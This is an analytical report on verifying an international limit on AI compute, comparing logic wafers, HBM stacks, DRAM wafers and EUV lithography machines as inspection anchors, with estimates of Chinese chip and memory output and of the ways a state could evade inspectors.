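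A wafer count could miss wafers that start in the older fab, go to the advanced fab for the difficult steps, and come back. Suppose that 2,000 of the wafers started in the older fab each month make this detour and then leave through the older fab's loading dock as ordinary products. If inspectors watched only the advanced fab's doors, its accounts would still balance. At 80 candidate dies per wafer and a yield of 20 percent, those 2,000 wafers would carry 32,000 working Ascend dies, enough for 16,000 processors a month before packaging losses.

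In December 2024, the US Department of Commerce issued guidance to exporters on connected buildings (Federal Register 2024). If chip production can span several connected buildings and one of them makes advanced chips, exporters should suspect that all of them do. Unless the exporter can show otherwise, the department treats them as a single facility. An inspectorate could adopt a similar rule and draw its boundary around every room that a wafer can reach without passing a checkpoint.

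That would deal with a bridge, but firms can also move machines between plants. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC's most advanced plant obtained American equipment stockpiled by two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, and by a Huawei fab in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips. The parties negotiated the deal in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. SMIC then expected to expand from 20,000 to 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of that year. If inspectors had surveyed the plant only once, in autumn 2024, their capacity figure would soon have been far too low.

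### Could a state hide a whole fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. They do not estimate how small such a fab could be. TSMC's original plan for Arizona, announced in 2020, gives some idea of the normal scale. The plant was to make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometre process and employ more than 1,600 people, with about $12 billion of spending by 2029.

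A covert programme would need far fewer wafers. To make 100,000 accelerators a year while losing one package in five, the programme in the last section would need 250,000 good dies. At 30 good dies a wafer, that is about 700 wafers a month, or 3.5 percent of the capacity in the Arizona plan. The fab would not shrink in proportion, because it would still need at least one of nearly every machine, as well as very clean air, pure water, dangerous gases and a steady supply of power. Its yield would also improve slowly because, as CSIS points out, engineers improve a process by seeing the results of many runs.

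SMIC's experience suggests that lithography machines are the best-known obstacle but not the only one. CSIS reports that SMIC had enough lithography equipment for its 7-nanometre expansion but was short of American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. A secret fab would need all of these machines, then spare parts and maintenance for as long as it ran. Patel and colleagues estimate that if the United States cut off equipment and servicing, China's existing fabs would be severely handicapped or inoperable within six months. That estimate may now be too short, because they were arguing for tighter controls and Chinese suppliers have had two years to improve since then.

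This dependence gives inspectors several things to look for. In its guidance, the Commerce Department warns exporters about an older fab that orders equipment for advanced chips, a distributor with no factory that orders machines normally customised for their user, and a customer that wants service on a machine someone has modified. It also warns about new customers whose managers or senior engineers overlap with those of a restricted company. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest keeping track of chip-fabrication experts, since a secret fab would have to recruit experienced people. An international inspectorate would need toolmakers and employers to report to it, and a state with its own toolmakers could hide some of this information.

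In the largest known effort to evade controls on chipmaking, companies obscured who controlled their fabs and what the fabs would make, but did not rely on hiding the buildings. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network of fabs, which was linked to Huawei, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They could locate several of the sites in satellite images, including an unrestricted company's cleanroom across the street from a restricted chipmaker. Similar concealment had already worked for SMIC, which started producing 7-nanometre chips in July 2021 at a plant everyone knew about. Outsiders identified the process only a year later, when TechInsights examined a chip from a bitcoin-mining machine.

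Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become more feasible as the compute threshold falls. This threshold is the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. At 30 good dies a wafer, 10,000 H100-class chips require about 330 wafers, while 100 chips require four. By their account, MIRI's draft begins monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which a single wafer could exceed. They add that a covert fab would still be bigger and easier to find than a data centre at the same threshold, so hidden data centres would defeat an agreement first.

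That seems right for a fab built from scratch, since processing four wafers takes almost the same machines as processing 400. It is less reassuring for pilot lines, where chipmakers and research institutes test new processes on small batches. If the threshold were very low, a state could exceed it with a few undeclared batches on such a line and would not need to hide a fab. Inspectors would therefore have to cover research lines as closely as factories.

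### Making do with an older process

A lower threshold also allows a state to use older technology. Nvidia's published figures give a rough idea of the disadvantage of doing so, because three generations of its data-centre chips had dies of nearly the same size.

| Chip | TSMC process | Die area | Trillions of 16-bit matrix operations a second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 125 | 300 W |
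| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 312 | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 814 mm² | 989 | 700 W |

It takes about eight V100s to match one H100, and together they use 3.4 times as much power. With A100s, it takes just over three chips and 1.8 times the power. Some of the H100's advantage comes from better design, so a new chip made on an old process would compare better with it than these older chips do. Older processes are good enough for some commercial AI chips. The American company Groq used a 14-nanometre process for its first chip, which runs trained models and uses no HBM.

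Low yield adds to the penalty for Huawei's chips. CSIS reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found Huawei's 910C about 60 percent as fast as an H100 at running models and unattractive for training them. A SMIC wafer with 16 working dies makes eight 910Cs, of which about six survive packaging. Those six match about 3.6 H100s at running models, while a TSMC wafer yields about 30 to 50 H100s. SMIC therefore needed roughly 8 to 14 times as many wafers for the same computing power.

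That is a heavy commercial burden, but a state could bear it. At those rates, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would take about 2,800 wafers, or four days of the 7-nanometre output that CSIS attributed to SMIC before its expansion. An inspectorate that covered only 5-nanometre processes and finer would miss all of these wafers. Extending coverage to 14 or 16 nanometres would add plants in several countries and many wafers for cars, networking equipment and cheaper phones.

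The state would still have to power the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. With chips as inefficient as the V100, the same computing power would take about 34 megawatts. A state that used an old process to avoid fab inspectors would therefore have a much larger data centre to hide.

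## Would DRAM wafers or HBM stacks be a better anchor?

Inspectors who wanted to monitor memory would do better to count finished HBM stacks than DRAM wafers, though as a cross-check rather than an anchor. Proposals often conflate wafers and stacks. DRAM wafers supply every phone, PC and server as well as AI chips, so inspectors would have to sort through even more unrelated products than at a logic fab. HBM stacks go almost entirely into AI chips, but a designer can build an AI chip without them, and Huawei seems to be doing so in large numbers.

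### When a memory wafer becomes HBM

A blank wafer entering a memory fab could become almost any kind of DRAM, because the same production lines make both HBM and standard DRAM (S&P Global, 2026). But the designs differ from the first masks onwards. An HBM die has space set aside for its vertical connections, and thousands of tiny contacts where a DDR5 die has a few rows of pads. Inspectors with access to the masks could therefore identify HBM before the wafer was finished. They would have far fewer designs to check than at a logic fab, because three companies make nearly all HBM and all follow a common standard.

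Inspectors without access to the masks would have to wait for the vertical connections to appear. Even these are not conclusive, because memory makers also use them to stack DRAM for high-capacity server modules. The base die under the DRAM is better evidence. It is also easier to count, because each HBM stack has exactly one base die but 8 or 12 DRAM dies. SK Hynix buys the base dies for HBM4, the newest generation, from TSMC, so inspectors could compare TSMC's shipments from Taiwan with SK Hynix's HBM4 output in South Korea.

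SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the vertical connections and stack the dies themselves. In China, several companies may share this work. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to do both jobs for CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. Some wafers might then leave CXMT without the vertical connections, and an inspector there could record them as ordinary DRAM.

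Counting finished stacks avoids this problem at declared plants, because the stack comes out as a tested part whether the maker joined the dies with a press or an oven. The method does matter when inspectors search for undeclared stacking lines, where equipment for making vertical connections is a better guide than bonders because every established stacking method needs those connections. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) already covers capacity for making these connections alongside the makers' HBM output.

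### How much DRAM goes into HBM

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). CXMT had 10 percent of all DRAM revenue.

Public estimates of the world's DRAM wafer output differ by about a third. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 1.7 million wafers a month. TrendForce relays a report that OpenAI's projected demand of 900,000 wafers a month would be nearly 40 percent of world output, which implies about 2.3 million. The calculations below use 2 million.

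TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM takes roughly a fifth of the DRAM wafers at the three leading makers.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

The wafer share is much higher because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

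HBM's share probably grew slowly in 2026 because ordinary memory had become so profitable. HBM makers agree on prices a year at a time, and the price of standard DRAM soared in the meantime. Since the first quarter, a wafer of DDR5 for large server modules has earned more than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce expects makers to move capacity between the two depending on HBM prices in 2027. Inspectors would therefore see production lines switch products for commercial reasons, which would make it somewhat easier for a state to hide an undeclared switch.

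CNAS also states that AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, but that figure includes ordinary memory in AI data centres. Inspectors can't tell a DDR5 module for an AI server from one for a bank's server, so the figure would make DRAM wafers look like a better anchor than they are.

### From DRAM wafers to accelerators

The table converts 10,000 DRAM wafers into Nvidia B300s, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each.

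| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 120 mm² each, so about 500 per wafer | 5 million |
| Dies that end up in working stacks | 70% | 3.5 million |
| Stacks | 12 DRAM dies each | 292,000 |
| Accelerators | 8 stacks each, no packaging losses | 36,000 |

The yield is SK Hynix's, according to Reuters' sources. They did not specify whether it applied to dies or stacks, so the table assumes that it covers all losses up to the finished stack. Ten thousand logic wafers would make 150,000 to 255,000 two-die accelerators, so each logic wafer needs four to seven DRAM wafers.

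Market totals give a lower figure. TrendForce cites an estimate that the world can make 40 exabytes (40 billion gigabytes) of DRAM in 2026. If HBM makes up 9 percent of that and uses 22 percent of 24 million wafers, each HBM wafer yields about 680 gigabytes. At that rate, 10,000 wafers would supply only 24,000 B300s. The gap might come from lower yields at Samsung and Micron, or from older dies that hold less data. Inspectors who knew the number of HBM wafers but not the yield or the design could therefore misjudge the number of accelerators by a third.

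The DRAM market is so large that even small counting errors are serious. One percent of the world's DRAM wafers is 240,000 wafers a year. If all of them carried HBM, they would supply enough memory for 570,000 to 870,000 B300s, about as many accelerators as 1 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers could supply. Counting HBM stacks is much safer. The same market totals imply about 100 million 36-gigabyte stacks a year, so losing track of 1 percent would hide enough memory for 125,000 B300s.

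Inspectors would have to count the stacks themselves, because public data can't replace the count. Epoch AI estimates HBM supply in dollars, partly from one maker's revenue and its assumed market share. TrendForce expects contract prices to rise to several times their current level in 2027. A revenue-based estimate could then jump even if the makers shipped no more stacks.

### AI chips without HBM

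AI chips use HBM because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. How much performance a chip loses without HBM depends on its workload.

A chip runs a language model in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so slow memory delays it little. During decode it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and has to fetch the model's weights again for each token. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, a chip that can fetch 1.6 terabytes a second can write at most 20 tokens a second for a single user. The limit rises to 50 at 4 terabytes a second and 100 at the B300's 8 terabytes a second. Chips normally serve many users at once and share each fetch among them, which raises total output but doesn't remove the disadvantage of slow memory.

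| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Terabytes a second | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | HBM | 144 GB | 4 | Due in the fourth quarter |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 | In mass production since the first quarter |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.6 | On sale |
| Groq's first chip | On the processor | 0.23 GB | 80 | Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 |
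| Cerebras WSE-3 | On the processor, which fills a wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 | OpenAI agreed in January to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems |

LPDDR is the low-power DRAM used in phones, and GDDR is the DRAM used in graphics cards. Neither needs stacks with a base die or an interposer. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT show the effect of going without HBM unusually clearly because they have the same processor dies. Their peak arithmetic speed is the same, but the 950PR has only 40 percent of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill to save scarce HBM for decode. The RTX Pro 6000 has the same bandwidth as the 950PR and about the same arithmetic speed, so it suits the same work.

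Huawei has not disclosed what type of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI infers that it resembles LPDDR, based on its bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that Huawei ships its own HBM from an unnamed source, which may be the 950PR's memory under Huawei's label. Inspectors counting HBM stacks would have to know if this memory is HBM before deciding whether to count the 950PR.

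Training resembles prefill in that the chip processes many tokens for each fetch of the weights, but it needs much more memory. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two for running the finished model. A developer can spread this over more chips, but then the chips spend more time exchanging data. Modern training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the developer rewards the good ones. That part is mostly decode, where slow memory reduces performance most.

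SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that GDDR and LPDDR were unsuitable for this kind of training and for running leading models at large scale. That is a good commercial argument, and Huawei's roadmap returns to faster memory. But a state violating an agreement could use 950PR-class chips for prefill and the less demanding parts of training, and save a small stock of HBM chips for the rest.

Groq and Cerebras avoid external memory by putting memory on the processor, which is extremely fast but takes a lot of silicon. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would need more than 300 of Groq's first chips just to hold its weights, but only one B200. Each Groq die is about 725 square millimetres, so 300 chips take more than four logic wafers even if every die works. Unlike Groq's chip, Cerebras machines can also train models, using weights fed in from an external store of ordinary DRAM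 and flash. The Emirati company G42 trained language models on an earlier version. A state that chose either design to escape memory inspectors would need many more logic wafers, or a supplier able to make a whole wafer work as one chip.

Counting DRAM wafers would cover LPDDR and GDDR, which a count of HBM stacks misses, but it would help very little in practice. By CNAS's ratio, 128 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM use only as much wafer area as 32 to 43 gigabytes of HBM, so the memory for a chip like the 950PR leaves a smaller gap in the wafer accounts than the same amount of HBM would. If that memory is standard LPDDR, its dies would also look the same as those in phones.

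### What the 2024 export controls did

China is the best test so far of what happens when a country loses its supply of HBM. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China, including stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make with American equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the rule applies to any stack delivering more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. CSIS reads this as covering HBM2E (from around 2020) and everything newer, while SemiAnalysis says the controls cover only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Samsung's HBM2E delivers about 410 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 3.7 per square millimetre, so CSIS appears to be right.

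An agreement could likewise define HBM by performance rather than by product name. But memory like the 950PR's would probably fall far below the threshold, so the definition would not cover chips that avoid HBM.

Exporters had until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, which Epoch AI values at about $1.4 billion. At eight stacks per processor, they would be enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis puts China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Epoch AI uses the same total, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

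Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleges that the distributors CoAsia and Faraday shipped non-working chips with HBM attached to China, presumably so that buyers could remove the stacks. Inspectors who stopped counting stacks once they entered a package would have recorded this memory as used. SemiAnalysis believes this trade ended after it published its findings, but Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still seeking HBM through unofficial channels, at up to several times the normal price.

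Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and breaks them down by where the memory comes from.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | Would a count of stacks made in 2026 include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | No |
| Old stockpile, freed up partly by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | No |
| CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | Mostly, if inspectors had access to Chinese plants |
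| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | Yes, but not as Huawei's unless inspectors traced each stack |

Only the 950PR figure comes from a reported production plan. The smuggling estimate is especially weak, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual growth in the two distributors' revenue and calls it speculative. Even so, these figures would have to be very wrong for stacks made in 2026 to account for most of Huawei's chips. The 950PRs alone, at roughly half an H100 each, would provide as much computing power as about 380,000 H100s, and even a perfect count of the world's HBM would miss all of them.

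### CXMT's progress

CXMT is trying to replace the lost imports, and it makes its DRAM without EUV machines. By the end of August 2026, it had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in the B300, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. One source said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

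CXMT's yield was only 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, the 10,000 wafers in the earlier example would supply between 10,000 and 16,000 B300s instead of 36,000. Such a wide range would also help a state cheat. If CXMT had a true yield of 30 percent and declared 20, it could hide one working stack in three, and nobody outside the plant would find the declaration surprising. Inspectors would need to count and retest rejected stacks, as they would with logic dies.

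These reports make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look high. At four stacks per chip, that many chips would need nearly a million working stacks in 2026, and Downing found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT could have been making more of the older HBM3, but a total below 240,000 chips seems more likely.

Epoch AI expects rapid growth, based on SemiAnalysis' estimates that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Export controls on tools may slow this growth less than intended. SemiAnalysis notes that CXMT can buy equipment for the vertical connections from Japan and can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost.

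### Does memory or logic limit Chinese output now?

For chips with HBM, memory has probably been the tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI reaches this conclusion from its production model, and prices support it. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), as HBM costs soared, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). CXMT decided to begin production even though most of its output is unusable, which also suggests that customers are desperate. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to need at most 20,000 of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC would be able to make in 2026.

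But Huawei is not SMIC's only customer. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) name SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Both accounts can be right, since a small designer may lack both wafers and HBM. Memory also matters less to the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's planned output. If Huawei can get enough LPDDR, the number of 950PRs it can make depends mainly on processor dies and packaging.

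Logic may soon become scarcer. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that other Chinese companies could still have phone chips made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's lines free for AI. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens that arrangement by ending an exemption. According to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), foreign fabs could previously make chips of 16 nanometres and below for Chinese designers without a licence if the fab or an approved packaging firm certified that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The newspaper cites market reports that TSMC has suspended the affected orders until customers obtain a licence, though TSMC had not responded to its questions. If designers of phone and car chips turn to SMIC instead, they will compete with Huawei for wafers just as CXMT's HBM production starts to grow.

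## Is EUV lithography a sufficient anchor?

SMIC makes Huawei's processor dies without any extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so an agreement that tracked only those machines would miss the dies. Every AI chip needs a logic wafer, but EUV is only one way to print it. EUV machines are still a tempting anchor because they are the easiest part of the supply chain to track.

### A few hundred machines from one supplier

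A lithography machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern onto a wafer by passing light through a mask or reflecting it off the mask. EUV light has a very short wavelength and can print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a US congressional subcommittee that each machine has more than 100,000 parts, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

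Few companies own EUV machines. TSMC alone had 56 percent of the world's supply in 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024), and Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron have most of the rest. The Dutch government has not let ASML export EUV machines to China since 2019. For now, any EUV machine in China would have to be smuggled in or built there, so inspectors could treat it as suspicious without working out what chips it was making.

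About 300 EUV machines were in use in March 2026, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. ASML sold 44 machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year and planned about 30 percent more capacity for 2027. At that pace, more than 400 would be in use by the end of 2027, which is still few enough to inspect one by one.

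ASML tools also need maintenance by the company about every six months, according to an industry expert cited in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). Inspectors could compare their register with ASML's service records and ask about any machine that had gone a year without a maintenance visit.

### What one machine can print

The number of wafers that one machine can support is

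wafers per month = exposures per hour × share of time in use × 730 hours ÷ EUV layers per wafer.

At 150 exposures an hour, 70 percent use and 20 EUV layers per wafer, one scanner could process about 3,800 wafers in 30 days. At the yields Epoch AI considers typical, these would hold enough working dies for 57,000 to 97,000 accelerators with two dies each.

Machine speed and the number of EUV layers both vary a good deal in practice. ASML rates its NXE:3600D at about 160 wafers an hour and the newer NXE:3800E at 220. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, and its original 3-nanometre process uses up to 25, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. The table shows how many wafers a month one machine could support under different assumptions.

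| Exposures by one machine | 14 EUV layers | 20 EUV layers | 25 EUV layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 an hour, 70% use | 5,500 | 3,800 | 3,100 |
| 160 an hour, 70% use (NXE:3600D) | 5,800 | 4,100 | 3,300 |
| 220 an hour, 70% use (NXE:3800E) | 8,000 | 5,600 | 4,500 |
| 570,000 a year (from Kandek's figures) | 3,400 | 2,400 | 1,900 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for AI chips. According to Kandek, making a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV exposures and 3.5 machines. That works out to about 65 exposures an hour per machine, averaged over the whole year. Machines stop for maintenance, and, as SemiAnalysis explains, they take longer to print layers that need a higher dose (the light energy that has to reach the wafer).

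Even 1,900 wafers a month is more than twice what the covert programme in the earlier examples would need to make 100,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of every machine. A state that built a secret fab around one machine would be taking a risk, since production would stop whenever the machine broke down.

For declared fabs, a count of EUV machines gives only an upper limit on output, and that limit is very loose for AI chips. The roughly 380,000 logic wafers that the four American designers used in 2025 needed about 5 to 10 million EUV exposures, at 14 to 25 layers per wafer. At Kandek's rate, 300 machines could make about 170 million exposures a year. The AI processors therefore needed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of that capacity, so a state with its own leading-edge fabs could double its output of AI dies without buying another machine.

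The upper limit also rises without new deliveries. ASML says many of its productivity upgrades now consist mainly of software and take little machine time to install. New models are also faster. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists the next model at 260 wafers an hour, and gives a figure of about 330 by 2031. An inspectorate would have to record each machine's software and settings as well as its location.

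Inspectors could count chips more accurately from the EUV machines' logs if the logs showed how many wafers each machine had exposed with each mask. But inspectors would then have to classify the masks and count the working dies, which amounts to monitoring wafers.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

Before EUV, chipmakers printed their finest layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and they still use it for most layers of a modern chip. The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer so that they can print finer detail. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

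smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the process but can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, has a limit of about 10 nanometres. The finest wiring on TSMC's 7-nanometre chips has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres ("7-nanometre" is a label, not a measurement), which is too fine for one DUV exposure.

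Multi-patterning gets round the limit by combining several sparse patterns into a dense one. In the simplest version, the fab works as follows:

1. It divides the pattern between two masks so that neighbouring lines are on different masks.
2. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, prints the first mask, and etches those lines into a temporary layer.
3. It coats the wafer again and aligns it with the second mask, to within a few nanometres.
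4. It prints the second set of lines in the gaps and etches them too.
5. It etches the combined pattern into the chip itself.

Self-aligned patterning needs fewer exposures. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a film on their sides, and removes the ridges, which leaves two thin lines where each ridge stood. Repeating the process gives four lines per ridge. The fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines to length, and many more deposition and etching steps. That helps explain why SMIC could have enough lithography machines for its expansion and still be short of other equipment.

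*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, estimates how many extra exposures a fab needs to make chips without EUV. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them, which adds roughly 12 to 36 exposures. AEI estimates that such a fab needs one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does.

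Each extra exposure lowers yield because it can misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. If each exposure ruined 1 percent of the dies, 12 would ruin 11 percent and 36 would ruin 30 percent.

### SMIC's chips and the AEI estimate

Advanced AI chips can be made without EUV at a bearable cost. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used no EUV, and TSMC used it to make Nvidia's A100 in 2020, openly and with good yields. An EUV register would therefore have missed one of the most important AI chips of the past decade.

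SMIC has since gone further with DUV. By the time of McGuire's testimony in November 2025, its SMIC South fab had China's largest 7-nanometre production line. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses a newer SMIC process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). AEI describes SMIC's 5-nanometre process as still in development and 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. McGuire said China still couldn't make 5-nanometre chips without EUV. Whether N+3 counts as a 5-nanometre process matters little to an agreement, since SMIC's 7-nanometre process is already good enough for AI chips.

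AEI calculates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024, based on a 70 percent share of sales that CNAS also reports. It estimates that these 90 machines, each with a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year, could support several million 7-nanometre wafers.

This estimate is also an upper limit. To reach 2.4 million exposures, a machine would have to run nonstop all year at 275 wafers an hour. Many of the machines also print memory or older kinds of chips. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year, which is far below several million. AEI was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had reason to emphasise how much the machines could do.

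AEI's more modest claim, that China's existing machines can print the 1.6 million dies Huawei is aiming for in 2026, is easier to accept. At 16 good dies a wafer, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. Even if each wafer took 116 exposures (80 plus the maximum of 36 extra), all on immersion machines, seven machines running at 70 percent of AEI's maximum speed would be enough. If they ran at a third of that speed, Huawei would need about 20. China has several hundred immersion machines, so lithography is unlikely to be what limits Huawei.

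An agreement has to limit absolute numbers, so the usual reply that Chinese output is small is not enough. AEI concedes that China produces only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, much less than Chinese AI companies want. This is a good answer to the fear that China is about to overtake the United States in chips. But 1.6 million dies, at two per processor, would still be enough for 800,000 processors before packaging losses, and an inspectorate that monitored only EUV machines would count none of them.

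### China's own lithography machines

A register of EUV machines also works only as long as ASML has no competitors. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype was complete by early 2025 and produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had yet to expose a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

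The light source is one of the main difficulties. Tom's Hardware reports that a team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed another prototype in October 2026, which produces 15 watts, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade other governments to lift export controls.

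The experts are judging whether China could compete with ASML, but a covert programme could accept a much slower machine. Suppose a Chinese machine matched the NXE:3800E in everything except the power of its light source, and its speed fell in proportion to that power. With 100 watts, it would expose about 37 wafers an hour. At 70 percent use and 20 layers, it would support about 900 wafers a month, enough for the covert programme's 100,000 accelerators a year. With 15 watts, it would support about 140 wafers a month. The calculation is only illustrative, because no Chinese machine is close to matching ASML's mirrors, wafer stages and reliability. Even so, it means that an inspectorate should extend its register to Chinese toolmakers before a commercially viable machine exists.

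The project also shows how long a state can keep such work out of the news. According to Tom's Hardware, it involves more than 3,000 researchers, yet Reuters did not report on the machine until months after it was completed. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

China is further along with immersion DUV than with EUV. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion machines, as Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. The machines reportedly print 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. They need more testing, and their speed and accuracy are unknown.

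Five machines is far fewer than the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships each year. But if seven good machines could print Huawei's dies for a year, even 20 poor ones could matter to an agreement. China requires new fabs to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna will have customers even if its machines are worse than ASML's. For now, Aishengna depends on parts from Japan, and late deliveries have held back production. Inspectors could use Japanese export records to check how many machines it makes.

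### EUV in memory

Samsung and SK Hynix print some layers of their recent DRAM with EUV, and memory makers are buying more of the machines. ASML expected its revenue from memory makers to grow by 75 percent in 2026. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) attributes the growth to new capacity for both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and to newer DRAM generations that need more EUV and immersion layers.

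A DRAM wafer still needs far fewer EUV exposures than a logic wafer. By Kandek's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. If the 3-nanometre wafers use 25 EUV layers each and the 5-nanometre wafers use 14, these logic wafers account for about 1.46 million of the 2 million exposures. That leaves about 540,000 for memory, or roughly three for each DRAM wafer.

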